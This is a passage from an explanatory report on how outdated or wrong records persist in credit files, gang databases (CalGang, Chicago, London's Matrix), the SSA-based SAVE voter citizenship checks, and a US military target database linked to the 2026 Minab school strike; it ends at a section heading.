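A credit bureau that misses the deadline can also delete a disputed account without investigating it. The CFPB alleges that Experian deleted more than 100,000 disputed accounts between February 2019 and February 2020 because it had not investigated them within 30 days. Experian later processed the disputes and restored some of the accounts. People whose accounts were restored may have seen a debt disappear, assumed they had won, and then found the debt in their file again months later.

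The law calls the return of a deleted entry reinsertion. It requires the furnisher to certify that the entry is accurate and the bureau to tell the consumer within five business days. An FTC study found only two cases of reinsertion, about 1% of the participants whose reports had changed. More recent findings show how entries can return unnoticed. Equifax kept a hidden record of most deleted entries so that it could block them if they came back, but the block worked only if certain details matched almost exactly. Experian blocked a deleted entry only if it came from the original furnisher, according to the CFPB. Lenders routinely sell unpaid debts, and when the buyer reports a debt under its own name, the bureau treats it as new. The person who had it deleted must then dispute it again.

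Deleting a correct entry from a credit file can also hurt the person it describes, unlike deleting one from a terrorist watchlist. Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, complained that the bureaus had wrongly deleted the record of a mortgage he had been paying for ten years. He told ProPublica that lender after lender refused to refinance his home or car because his credit history was now too short.

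### Seven years in America, six months in Germany

Most negative entries in American credit files expire after seven years even if nobody complains, though some bankruptcies can stay for ten. This expiry rule is stronger than the EU's for sanctions because nobody can renew an entry. It also limits how stale a file can get. With a seven-year limit, a steady flow of new entries and the illustrative rate used earlier, the stale share of a list that nobody checked would level off at about 28%.

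The rule depends on the date the borrower first fell behind. A furnisher that reports a later date restarts the time limit, which the industry calls "re-aging". Wu and colleagues list it among the common furnisher errors. Re-aging makes an entry that was due to disappear look recent, and a lender reading the report cannot tell that the date is wrong.

A late payment from six years ago is still a fact, but the conclusion that the borrower is a bad risk may be out of date. The time limit on reporting it is a judgement about how long the past should count. Lenders have a legitimate interest in a long limit, since people who have defaulted before are more likely to default again. If bureaus remove records too soon, lenders may charge careful borrowers more to cover the extra losses.

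The EU's Court of Justice considered that question in December 2023, in cases about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. German courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency proceedings. Germany's public insolvency register shows such a release for six months, but SCHUFA had copied the information and kept it for three years under an industry code of conduct. The court ruled that a private bureau may not keep this information for longer than the public register does, and that people can demand its deletion after that. The release was meant to let them take part in economic life again, and German lawmakers had already decided how long lenders needed to know about it. SCHUFA had cut its own period to six months earlier that year, while the case was pending.

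Under the ruling, a copy of a public record now has to expire no later than the original, but no such rule covered the copies of Rahinah Ibrahim's watchlist record.

The second SCHUFA ruling, on the same day, concerned scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would not reveal how it weighted the information because it considered this a trade secret. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the result, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

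Where the law allows automated decisions of this kind, people can generally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In February 2025, in an Austrian case, the court ruled that they are also entitled to an explanation they can understand of how the company used their data, though not necessarily to the formula itself. An applicant who learns that an unpaid phone bill lowered the score can at least check whether the bill was theirs.

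## Gang databases whose entries were meant to expire

California's police share a database of suspected gang members called CalGang, which deletes a person's entry after five years unless officers add new evidence against them. An entry records a suspicion, often about someone no court has convicted, whereas the seven-year limit on credit files covers recorded events such as a missed payment. CalGang had been running for nearly two decades when state auditors examined it in 2016, so it is a good test of whether an expiry date removes wrong and outdated labels. Chicago's police kept similar records with no expiry date, and in London removal depended largely on evidence that someone had left gang life.

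### How officers add someone

An officer who stops someone on the street or books them into jail notes anything that suggests gang membership. Often a clerk or another officer types the details into the CalGang database. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) lists ten criteria, and a person normally had to meet two to be entered. Admitting gang membership during a jail housing interview was enough by itself.

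Police recorded an admission of gang membership in 58% of first entries and gang tattoos in 43%. They recorded seeing the person with documented gang members in 44% of first entries, in a gang area in 30%, and wearing gang clothing in 25%. Only 11% involved an arrest for a typical gang offence. A teenager could therefore meet two criteria by walking home through a gang area with a neighbour who was already in the database.

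Police officials told the auditors that a listing had little effect, because CalGang only points to arrest reports and other documents that officers must rely on before they act. The auditors found at least four appeal cases that cited CalGang to support opinions about whether someone was a gang member. Three agencies also admitted using it to screen job applicants or military recruits. A sergeant at one of them defended the practice by saying that the armed forces do not want to train gang members to use weapons.

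### What the auditors found

The auditors checked the entries for 100 people, 25 from each of four local samples, against the underlying paperwork. The police could not justify listing 13 of them, seven of whom came from the Sonoma County sample. Of the 563 criteria recorded for the 100 people, 131 (23%) lacked adequate support. The samples were the same size but the agencies were not, so 13% is not an estimate for the whole state.

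Some of the 13 people with unsupported entries could still have been gang members with badly kept files. But the auditors were lenient. They accepted an officer's written statement that a tattoo or a jacket was gang-related, and objected only when the paperwork contained no such observation.

Some of the missing evidence should have been easy to produce. Of the 70 entries that cited a gang-type arrest, 29 lacked support, and in nine of those the auditors could find no arrest at all. Eight of the 11 entries that cited a reliable informant also lacked support. In one of those eight, a Los Angeles police official said the reliable source "would be the officer making the determination". In Sonoma, CalGang recorded that a man had admitted gang membership, but he had told jail staff that he was not currently in the gang and did not want to be housed with its members. The only supported evidence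 against him was that an officer had seen him in the garage of a house that a documented gang member had just left.

According to their recorded birth dates, 42 people were less than a year old when police listed them, and police recorded 28 of them as having admitted to being gang members. Presumably someone had mistyped the dates. The errors matter mainly because no one had noticed them, although a simple automatic check would have caught them.

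Similar mistakes stopped the expiry rule from working for some people. CalGang's software counted five years from the date of the latest evidence, and for long periods it accepted dates in the future. As a result, 628 people had deletion dates beyond the limit, and 257 of them were due to stay for more than 100 more years. One entry had evidence dated 9992, so the software scheduled its deletion for 9997. The contractor said it had started blocking future dates in 2014, but 115 of the affected people were still listed in June 2016. A separate programming fault had kept three people in the database for seven to 13 years too long.

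### Expiry did nearly all the removing

The 628 bad dates affected about 0.4% of the more than 150,000 people in CalGang. The deletion rule worked for most of the others, as the auditors' yearly counts show.

| Year | People added | Deleted automatically | Deleted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 30,052 | 19,736 | 832 |
| 2011 | 24,688 | 26,340 | 429 |
| 2012 | 20,546 | 29,533 | 264 |
| 2013 | 17,160 | 32,892 | 167 |
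| 2014 | 17,607 | 34,738 | 199 |
| 2015 (to 23 November) | 14,934 | 33,262 | 169 |

Automatic deletion removed about 86 people from CalGang for every one whom an official deleted by hand. The auditors warned that the database was not reliable enough for precise figures, but the difference is too large for that to matter. The people removed automatically did not have to know that they were listed, find a lawyer or persuade anyone. The rule removes mistaken entries along with stale ones, because no one has to work out which is which.

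Many entries can go stale even if each is deleted after five years. With a steady flow of new entries and no renewals, about 21% of the list would be stale at any moment at the rate of change used for illustration earlier (λ = 0.1). If people stayed in a gang for three years on average (λ = 1/3), the figure would be 51%.

People can stay in CalGang for longer than five years because one new piece of evidence restarts the limit. In 2015 the average person had been in the database for five and a half years, so police must have renewed a great many entries. The rule is stricter than the EU's renewal of sanctions, where a single vote can extend a whole list, because officers need something new about each person. But the new evidence can be another sighting in clothes or on a street that police associate with a gang, and police may stop people they already suspect more often. Nearly a quarter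 of the criteria that the auditors checked were unsupported, so careless entries could extend people's time in the database as well as put them there.

The gangs themselves had no expiry date. The Los Angeles police had no record of criminal activity by one gang since 2008, although they found some arrests after the auditors asked. Administrators removed gangs with fewer than three listed members but did not check whether larger ones were still active. Meeting a documented member counted as evidence, so former members of a defunct gang who stayed friends could have their entries renewed for meeting each other.

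### What changed after 2017

A 2017 state law put the California Department of Justice in charge of CalGang, and the department's regulations followed in October 2020. They kept the five-year limit on entries for adults, set a three-year limit for minors and barred entries for anyone under 13. They also set requirements for listing a gang and a limit on how long its listing is kept. Police may not disclose entries for decisions about jobs, housing, education or military service, or for immigration enforcement, unless another law requires it.

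CalGang's largest problem came from deliberately false entries, which an expiry date does little to prevent. LAist (2020) reported that prosecutors had charged three Los Angeles officers with falsifying records, after reports that officers were wrongly identifying people as gang members. More than 20 others were under investigation. The city's police stopped using CalGang, and the state blocked access to their entries, which made up nearly a quarter of the almost 80,000 names then in the database.

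By 30 September 2025 CalGang held 9,948 records (some people have more than one), about 93% fewer than a decade earlier. Expiry doesn't account for the whole decline, because the state also deletes the data of agencies that leave, and additions had been falling since before the reforms. In the year to September 2025, automatic deletion removed at least 1,982 records, while only 20 individual records failed the state's audits. In those audits, 117 gangs also failed. When a gang no longer meets the requirements, its members' records must also be removed, so checking one gang can correct many entries.

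People can now ask the police to remove them from a gang database and petition a court if the police refuse. The numbers of requests and petitions are in a spreadsheet accompanying the department's annual report, which gives no statewide success rate. Starting in 2014, California required police to notify most minors and their parents before listing them, but the auditors found that the Los Angeles and Santa Ana police had failed to give proper notice in more than 70% of 129 cases. Few of the families who were notified contested the listing, possibly because the letters explained so little.

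### Chicago and London

Chicago police had no expiry rule for gang labels. When the city's inspector general reviewed their gang records in April 2019, the information was spread over at least 18 forms and computer systems. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Inquiry on CPD’s “Gang Database”* (2021), the police did not tell people they had been labelled, had no appeals process, did not regularly review or purge old labels, and had no internal way to amend wrong ones. Arrest cards alone labelled 134,242 people as gang members. One of them was nine years old when listed and stayed on for 19 years, according to WTTW News' *Police Oversight Board Votes to Permanently Scrap New Chicago Gang Database* (2023).

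The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds a Lack of Controls and Procedural Fairness Protections* reports that more than 500 outside agencies, including immigration authorities, could use the data, and that the city had no agreements governing what they did with it. It was also unclear who used the data, since police data showed the city's schools as the third most frequent outside user, but school officials told the inspector general that they did not use it at all (The Daily Line, 2019).

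The police agreed to build a new system with an appeals process but refused to purge all the old records. Two years later the inspector general found minimal progress, and officers were still relying on the old data. By December 2022 officials had cut the old list to 35,091 people and had entered only 1,074 in its replacement. The delay came partly from trying to verify old entries before moving them, which is hard to do for 20 years of records at once. The low count in the new system therefore doesn't mean that the other labels were false. In September 2023 a civilian oversight commission voted unanimously to abandon the replacement.

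London's Gangs Violence Matrix was much smaller and had a stricter entry test on paper. The Metropolitan Police required reliable intelligence from more than one source that someone belonged to a gang, then scored each person for violence and graded them red, amber or green. Police removed more than 4,000 names over the life of the list, but some of the biggest cuts followed outside pressure. The Mayor of London announced that the list had shrunk by 31% to 2,676 people after a review the mayor had ordered. In 2022, days before a court hearing, the police removed more than 1,100 people, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. The human rights group Liberty represented the claimants in the lawsuit, and its *Harms of Gangs Matrix set to be repeated, groups warn* (2024) says the case forced the police to concede that the Matrix was unlawful.

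The police withdrew the Matrix on 13 February 2024 and said they would destroy the data a year later. They kept the data until then only so that people could ask what it held on them. The Matrix's replacement scores people on offences, includes them for a limited time and is not shared with partner agencies, according to Ffrench and Whitfield. Ffrench, one of the claimants against the Matrix, and Whitfield still consider the replacement discriminatory because 67% of the people on it are Black.

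### Do old ties still predict violence?

Police have a serious reason to want to keep old entries. Gang feuds can last for years, and a man who has left his gang may still be a target or be drawn back in when a friend is shot. In 2021 a former deputy chief in Chicago told the city council that officers needed to know people's affiliations to prevent "retaliatory violence". In a 2019 letter quoted by ProPublica, the police superintendent had similarly argued that the city's gang conflicts had "existed and evolved for generations".

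London's police followed 7,000 people who had been on the Matrix for five years and counted the offences for which each received a conviction, caution or warning. Offending rose before people were added to the list, fell sharply while they were on it and declined more gradually after they came off. The police inferred that the Matrix was "key in reducing risk" and saved lives.

The data do not establish that the list caused the fall in offending. Officers add people when their offending is at its worst, so a fall afterwards is likely even if the list does nothing. Some of those people would also have been in prison, and all of them were getting older. The police describe no comparison group of similar people who were never listed. Offending continued to fall after removal, which suggests that the people officers chose to remove were not a growing danger. But this can't show what would happen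 if everyone were removed on a fixed date, including those officers would have kept.

A better test would follow people whose entries had expired and compare their later violence with that of similar people who had never been listed. If the expired group were much more violent, five years would be too short. Chicago police told the inspector general that gang labels often become inaccurate as soon as officers record them, which is some evidence that five years is not too short. California's rule is a reasonable compromise because police can keep an active member listed as long as they have something new to report. The danger is that the rule treats an active member whom police have not observed the same as one who has quit.

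### The interview sheet on Kilmar Abrego Garcia

On 28 March 2019 Kilmar Abrego Garcia was looking for construction work outside a Home Depot in Hyattsville, Maryland. He was a Salvadoran who had entered the United States illegally as a teenager. A local officer stopped him and three other men, and told the Prince George's County police that he recognised one of them as a member of MS-13, a violent gang with roots in El Salvador. Detectives from the county's gang unit interviewed all four men and filled out a "gang field interview sheet" on each.

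Abrego Garcia's sheet listed his Chicago Bulls hat and a hoodie with pictures of presidents whose eyes, ears and mouths were covered by money. It also cited a confidential informant who said he was an active member of MS-13's "Westerns" clique. The form required detectives to tick at least two boxes, and they ticked five, according to The Baltimore Banner. One box was for being arrested with a known gang member and another was for being seen with one, so a single encounter could count twice, as it can under California's two-criteria test.

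Abrego Garcia denied belonging to a gang at the time and has denied it ever since. The county police neither arrested nor charged him. In an April 2025 statement, reproduced in Southern Maryland News Net's *Prince George’s County Police Department Releases Statement on Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (2025), they said they had received no new intelligence on him in the intervening six years. They added that one of the detectives who helped produce the sheet later pleaded guilty to misconduct in an unrelated matter and lost his job.

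Immigration officers took Abrego Garcia into custody on the day of the stop and used the allegation to oppose his release on bail. Parloff (2025) reconstructs that April's hearing in *Abrego Garcia and MS-13*. Judge Elizabeth Kessler was reluctant to rely on the clothes but accepted the informant's word, although the defence could question neither the informant nor the detective. She also noticed that the federal form linked the arrest to a murder investigation, while the county's sheet recorded that the men had been loitering. Abrego Garcia had to prove that he was not dangerous, and she ruled that he had failed to rebut the allegation. An appeal board upheld her decision. According to his later lawsuit, the Westerns clique operated on Long Island, New York, a state where he had never lived.

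That October another immigration judge found his testimony credible and barred the government from deporting him to El Salvador, because a rival gang had threatened him there. He went home and reported to immigration officials once a year. In March 2025 they arrested him and flew him to a Salvadoran prison for terrorists. The government admitted that this was an "administrative error" but maintained that he was a verified, ranking member of MS-13. Attorney General Pam Bondi released 13 pages of the 2019 records to support the claim, according to the Washington Examiner's *DHS reveals evidence supporting Abrego Garcia’s MS-13 ties*. The State Department had listed MS-13 as a terrorist organisation in February 2025, so officials could now call him a terrorist based on a sheet that listed him only as a gang member.

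Federal judges gave the evidence little weight. In April 2025, Judge Paula Xinis, who ordered the government to bring him back, called the allegation "vague" and "uncorroborated", Fortune (2025) reported. After his return, the government prosecuted him in Tennessee for smuggling migrants and presented new witnesses. In June, the magistrate judge, Barbara Holmes, wrote that the government's evidence of gang membership was "simply insufficient", in a ruling quoted by Law & Crime. A month later, another federal judge wrote that concluding he was a member would require so many inferences that it "would border on fanciful", according to PolitiFact.

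Kessler had put the burden of proof on Abrego Garcia, while the later judges expected the government to support its own claim, so their rulings contradict hers less directly than they seem to. None of the judges held a trial on whether he had ever belonged to MS-13. The Tennessee case ended for a different reason in May 2026, when the judge dismissed the charges as a vindictive prosecution, according to Techdirt's *Judge Dismisses Charges Against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (2026). News From The States' *‘Free of everything evil’* (2026) reports that Abrego Garcia left the United States for Spain in November.

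Under California's five-year rule, his county entry would have lapsed in March 2024, a year before the deportation, because the police had nothing new to add. The copy in his immigration file and Kessler's finding, both made within a month of the stop, would have remained. To keep the allegation from federal authorities, Maryland would have needed something like California's later ban on disclosing gang entries for immigration enforcement, applied from the first day.

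## Old citizenship records used to check voter rolls

When a permanent resident gets a Social Security number, the Social Security Administration (SSA) records that the person is not a citizen, which is correct at the time. If the person later becomes a citizen, nobody has to tell the SSA, and the old record can stay in place for decades. These outdated records did little harm while the SSA used them mainly to run its benefit programs, but in 2025 the federal government began using them to check voter rolls.

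A naturalisation certificate usually settles in minutes whether someone is a citizen, unlike gang membership, which officials can dispute for years. But it is difficult to get the certificate to whoever is reading the old record.

### Where the government records citizenship

The United States has no single register of its citizens. Several agencies record citizenship for their own purposes.

| Record | Main purpose | When the agency usually updates it |
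|---|---|---|
| Immigration files at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Deciding on residence and naturalisation | When it naturalises someone |
| Passport files at the State Department | Issuing passports | When a citizen applies for one |
| Social Security master file | Tracking earnings and paying benefits | When the holder asks for a new card or claims a benefit |
| State driver-licence files | Issuing licences | When the driver next shows identity documents |

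Even the immigration files have gaps, because a child can become a citizen automatically when a parent naturalises and never apply for a certificate.

The SSA checks citizenship again when someone claims a benefit, which is soon enough for its own purposes. But an election office needs to know who is a citizen on the day it checks the roll, and by then the SSA's record may be 20 years out of date. In *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), Judge Sparkle Sooknanan cites internal reviews from 2025 in which DHS warned that weaknesses in the SSA's data could cause "incomplete or false results".

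### Texas in 2019

Texas had already tried something similar with driver-licence records. The Texas Tribune (2025) recounts that in January 2019 the secretary of state announced that 95,000 registered voters might not be citizens and that more than half had voted. The state had flagged registered voters who had shown a noncitizen's document, such as a green card, when they got a licence, but many had since naturalised.

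Within days, state officials phoned counties to say that some of the names should not be on the list, because those voters had proved their citizenship when they registered at a licence office. The state settled the resulting lawsuit that spring, agreeing to flag only people who had shown a noncitizen's document after registering to vote. This test is sensible because a green card shown after registration is evidence that the voter was not a citizen when registering. Someone who showed one earlier may have become a citizen before registering, as immigrants ordinarily do.

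### How SAVE came to read Social Security records

DHS runs an online service called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), which agencies use to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. States have also used it to check voters since 2005, but until 2025 they could look up only one person at a time and needed that person's DHS number. Election offices rarely have those numbers, and most people born in the United States have never had one.

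In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. Two months later USCIS (2025), the DHS agency that handles naturalisation and runs SAVE, announced that states could search by Social Security number and submit many names at once. By November states could search with only the last four digits. Solicitor General D. John Sauer (2026), in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, reported 59.7 million voter queries between January 2025 and April 2026 and agreements by 27 states to use the new system to check their rolls.

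### Anthony Nel's registration

Anthony Nel, a 29-year-old who lives near Dallas, had been a citizen for more than ten years and a regular voter for nine. In October 2025, Texas ran its entire roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE, which flagged him as a possible noncitizen.

To run such a check, a state uploads a spreadsheet of names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE sends this data to the SSA, which returns a citizenship code for each person it can match. For example, "A" means a US citizen and "B" means a foreigner with permission to work. Nel said in a sworn statement that his SSA record still listed him as a noncitizen.

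If the state or the SSA has the voter's DHS number, SAVE next searches immigration and other federal records, and an analyst reviews the case if those do not confirm citizenship. This second search can find a naturalisation that was never reported to the SSA. Without the number, the automated search stops. SAVE then sends the state a request for the number, which the state probably does not have, and the state's agreement with DHS calls for it to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

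Texas sent its counties a list of 2,724 voters. According to The Texas Tribune, the counties had to write to each voter asking for proof of citizenship and cancel the registration of anyone who did not respond within 30 days. If proof arrives later, the county must reinstate the voter immediately. Joffe-Block reports in *Trump's SAVE citizenship tool is looking for noncitizen voters* that Nel did not reply in time and lost his registration. It was still cancelled when he made his sworn statement.

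The burden of proof is therefore on the voter, whereas in a credit dispute it is on the companies. A Texan who does not answer the county stays flagged and loses their registration. But failing to reply is poor evidence that someone is not a citizen, because people move, miss letters or are afraid to respond. Remi Garza, who runs elections in Cameron County on the Mexican border, heard from the relative of a registered voter who was hesitant to bring documents into a county building. Another official thought that reports of immigration officers arresting citizens might be deterring people.

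A voter who does reply sends the proof to the county, not to the SSA. The old code could trigger another flag at the next check unless the voter also updates the SSA record or the state keeps a note of the result.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a state has a million registered voters. A hundred of them are noncitizens, and another 1,000 are naturalised citizens whose old records still list them as noncitizens. The records are correct for 99.9% of the voters. But if the state flags everyone listed as a noncitizen, it will flag 1,100 people, of whom 1,000 (91%) are citizens.

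If a second check, against fresher immigration files, clears 97% of the wrongly flagged citizens, 30 wrong flags remain alongside the 100 right ones and make up 23% of the total. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of noncitizens, always with 1,000 stale records and assuming that both checks catch every noncitizen.

| Noncitizens per million voters | Wrong flags, old records only | Wrong flags after second check |
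|---|---|---|
| 13 | 99% | 70% |
| 100 | 91% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 3% |

The top row is close to what Utah found. Its lieutenant governor, Deidre Henderson (2026), reported that a review of more than two million records had confirmed 27 noncitizens. When noncitizens are that rare, even a good second check leaves mostly citizens on the list.

For the same reason, an overall accuracy rate is nearly useless for judging the flags. DHS lowered its stated accuracy rate for SAVE in 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026), which quoted a supporter who was still "pretty happy with that for a government program". She compared SAVE with E-Verify, a DHS system for checking new employees that wrongly flags fewer than two in 1,000. At two in 1,000, Texas would have wrongly flagged about 36,000 voters. It flagged 2,724 in all, so SAVE evidently did much better than that, and than the state's own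 list of 95,000 in 2019. But this doesn't show how many of the 2,724 were citizens.

### What the checks found

No state has published a complete account of its flags, with every one tested against documents. The available results also count different things.

| State | People flagged or investigated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa (2024 list) | 2,176 | 277 confirmed noncitizens |
| Texas (October 2025) | 2,724 | Some confirmed citizens; total unknown |
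| Florida | 835 | 198 "likely noncitizens" |
| Georgia (to June 2026) | 2,549 | DHS describes all as noncitizens |

Iowa's list is the closest real case to the middle column of the worked example. Officials listed registered voters who had told the state's transport department within the previous 12 years that they were not citizens. After gaining access to SAVE, they used it to check the names. Raw Story's *Iowa claims to find hundreds of noncitizens on voter rolls* reports that only about 13% were noncitizens. In this case SAVE was the remedy, because its information was more recent than the licence records.

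Texas had better evidence in its own files but did not check it first, much the same mistake it had made in 2019. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that hundreds of the flagged voters had registered through the Department of Public Safety, which issues licences and keeps copies of the documents people show. Registering there does not prove citizenship, since a foreigner can get a licence by proving legal residence. But when the state checked the files, it confirmed that some of the flagged voters were citizens, including 11 in Travis County, and told counties to reinstate them immediately.

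The Florida figures come from *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?* (Putterman, 2026). Investigators did not class the other 637 people as likely noncitizens, but the figures do not show that all of them were citizens. In Missouri, a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found hundreds of wrong flags and concluded that DHS had rushed the new system into use before it could reliably find people's latest citizenship status.

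The broadest estimate so far appeared after the November elections. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) describes an examination of SAVE in which 22% of the people flagged were citizens. That error rate is far lower than the one for Iowa's licence records and would be consistent with an effective second check. Some of the other 78% may also be citizens, however, because it can be hard to tell citizens from noncitizens when they don't answer the letter.

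### The case for checking

Federal law requires states to keep accurate voter rolls, and for most of their history states have relied on people to swear that they are citizens. Some of those declarations are false or mistaken, and a state can't know how many unless it checks. The 277 people in Iowa and the 27 in Utah really were noncitizens on the rolls. *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens* (Lucas, 2026) lists at least seven states that identified such registrations in the first half of 2026.

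Critics should take seriously Sauer's further argument that the update leaves fewer citizens unconfirmed, because the old SAVE system could not confirm the citizenship of most people born in the United States and the new one can. Sauer also notes that the lower courts never found that the update made SAVE less accurate. DHS has since corrected the results it gave to at least five states and has added passport data, which should clear many naturalised citizens whose SSA records are out of date.

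But the update also let states check many more people. A fault that affects one voter in 10,000 matters little when clerks look up a few doubtful cases by hand. If a state uploads 18 million names, it affects 1,800 people, each of whom may have 30 days to find a certificate. The checks are easiest to defend when the state searches its own files before writing to anyone and does not treat an unanswered letter as proof that a voter is not a citizen.

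Some larger claims have much less evidence to support them. In July 2026 the DHS secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said there were 250,000 noncitizens on voter rolls, but neither he nor his department explained the figure, according to PolitiFact. David Becker, who runs an election research centre, cited a White House official as saying that the figure came from a comparison with commercial data. Such data lacks Social Security and licence numbers, so Becker expected many false matches. By contrast, SAVE had checked 49.5 million registrations by January 2026, and officials had referred about 10,000 of them for investigation, or one in 5,000.

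### The courts and the 2026 elections

The League of Women Voters and a privacy group sued over the new system in September 2025. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency must normally show, before sharing a personal record without consent, that the new use is compatible with the reason it collected the record. In June 2026 Sooknanan ruled that the SSA and DHS had broken this law and the Social Security Act, and had not given the public the required chance to comment first. Nel and other members of the League had given the SSA their details to get Social Security numbers, with no reason to think that an old entry would affect their right to vote. Sooknanan set the new system aside but did not decide a separate claim that the data was too inaccurate to use.

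The government argued that the voters had no right to sue, because Texas had cancelled the registrations and SAVE had only reported their citizenship as unconfirmed. Sooknanan relied on *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the case about false terrorist alerts, and held that falsely telling a state that a voter is not a citizen causes an injury similar to defamation.

The government's description of SAVE is also hard to reconcile with its own announcements. Sauer wrote that SAVE never definitively asserts that someone is not a citizen. Yet the Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026) summarises DHS findings that refer to 2,549 "noncitizen registrants" in Georgia. In Texas, a "not confirmed" result was reported as "potential noncitizen" in a letter, and the registration was then cancelled, although nobody had learned anything new about the voter.

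DHS switched off the new system after the June ruling. In July a federal court in Florida ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio, which had a settlement guaranteeing them Social Security searches. On 4 September an appeals court in Washington refused to revive the system for everyone else. Later that month the Supreme Court allowed DHS to use it while the appeal continues, with three justices dissenting, according to the docket in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026).

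The ruling came too late to have much effect on the elections of 3 November. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, which began on 5 August. In October 2024, however, the Supreme Court let Virginia go on removing alleged noncitizens days before an election, although a lower court had found that the state was probably breaking the rule and had removed eligible voters (Roll Call, 2024). Still, five weeks before the 2026 vote, the search for noncitizens had not produced any purge large enough to matter, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). With the election over, states can use SAVE for large-scale removals again.

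## The military target database and the Minab school strike

A Texan who loses a voter registration because of an old Social Security record can get it back by showing a certificate, but people inside a building on a military target list have no such remedy. The list is secret, and the first sign of an entry may be a missile. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had been a school for about ten years, but a US database still listed it as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

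The designation was stale because the building had once belonged to the base but no longer did. The Pentagon had not released its investigation's findings when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* on 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the American side therefore comes from anonymous officials, who disagree on some points.

### From database entry to missile

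The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency records foreign military sites in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes MIDB as a 1980s product that still depends heavily on manual input. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target data. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, so the age of the Minab entry was not unusual.

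An entry in the database is not an order to attack. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps its own target list, and its officers write strike plans, with coordinates, for some of the listed sites. Military lawyers review the plans and a commander approves them. Analysts may also recheck the intelligence behind a target, an optional step called target vetting.

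Several offices share the job of keeping the information current. The DIA maintains the data, but intelligence officers should update and verify old data with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer. Sharing the job can add protection, but only if each office does its own checking. For example, if three offices each caught 80% of stale entries independently, 0.8% would get past all three, compared with 20% if the second and third offices assumed that the first had already checked.

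### A base becomes a school

Between 2013 and 2016, the building was fenced off from the rest of the base, watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike. The new occupants painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. AP found in a reconstruction of the attack that the school was one of more than 30 with the same name for children from families with close ties to the IRGC or other state institutions, though it also took other local children.

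People in Minab knew all this, and the school had been visible online for years. Just Security describes strong visual signs of a school from above, but the former officials interviewed for Semafor's report *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) thought the changes were subtle. Both descriptions could be right. The IRGC still used other buildings on the block, so an analyst who only wanted to confirm that the base was active would have done so correctly without noticing the school, while one who checked the purpose of each building would have been much more likely to notice it.

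To correct the record at this stage, someone at the DIA would have had to compare new images with old ones and change the entry. But the New York Times (2026) reported that the agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy. The navy became a top priority when the war began, and by then the entry was about ten years out of date.

### The note of 2019

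In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among the agencies and the officers who developed targets did not know about it.

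For seven years, the US government had the correct information in one system and an outdated label in another. When officials corrected Rahinah Ibrahim's No Fly entry, wrong copies remained elsewhere. In the Minab case, CENTCOM received the outdated label but not the correction. Linking the two systems would have helped, as would a rule requiring analysts to report any mistake they find to the DIA, and requiring the DIA to either change the entry or explain why not.

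Analysts reviewed the site several more times after 2019, and none of them updated the database. The published accounts do not give the dates or purpose of these reviews. According to The Decoder, the New York Times found that the military had used seven-year-old imagery. That would date the pictures to about 2019, at least three years after the conversion, so they should already have shown the fence and the sports field. If those dates are right, old pictures cannot be the whole explanation, and someone must also have misread them or not looked at them closely.

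The Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and mosques, might have saved the school. Updating these lists was part of the work of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress ordered created in 2022. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut the center's staff after taking office in 2025, and the updating stopped. Wes Bryant, who had worked there since 2024, told AP that people at the Pentagon knew very well that the list was out of date. AP does not say whether the Minab school was on it. If it was, a simple comparison would have shown the same building listed as both a target and a protected site.

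### Warnings that commanders bypassed

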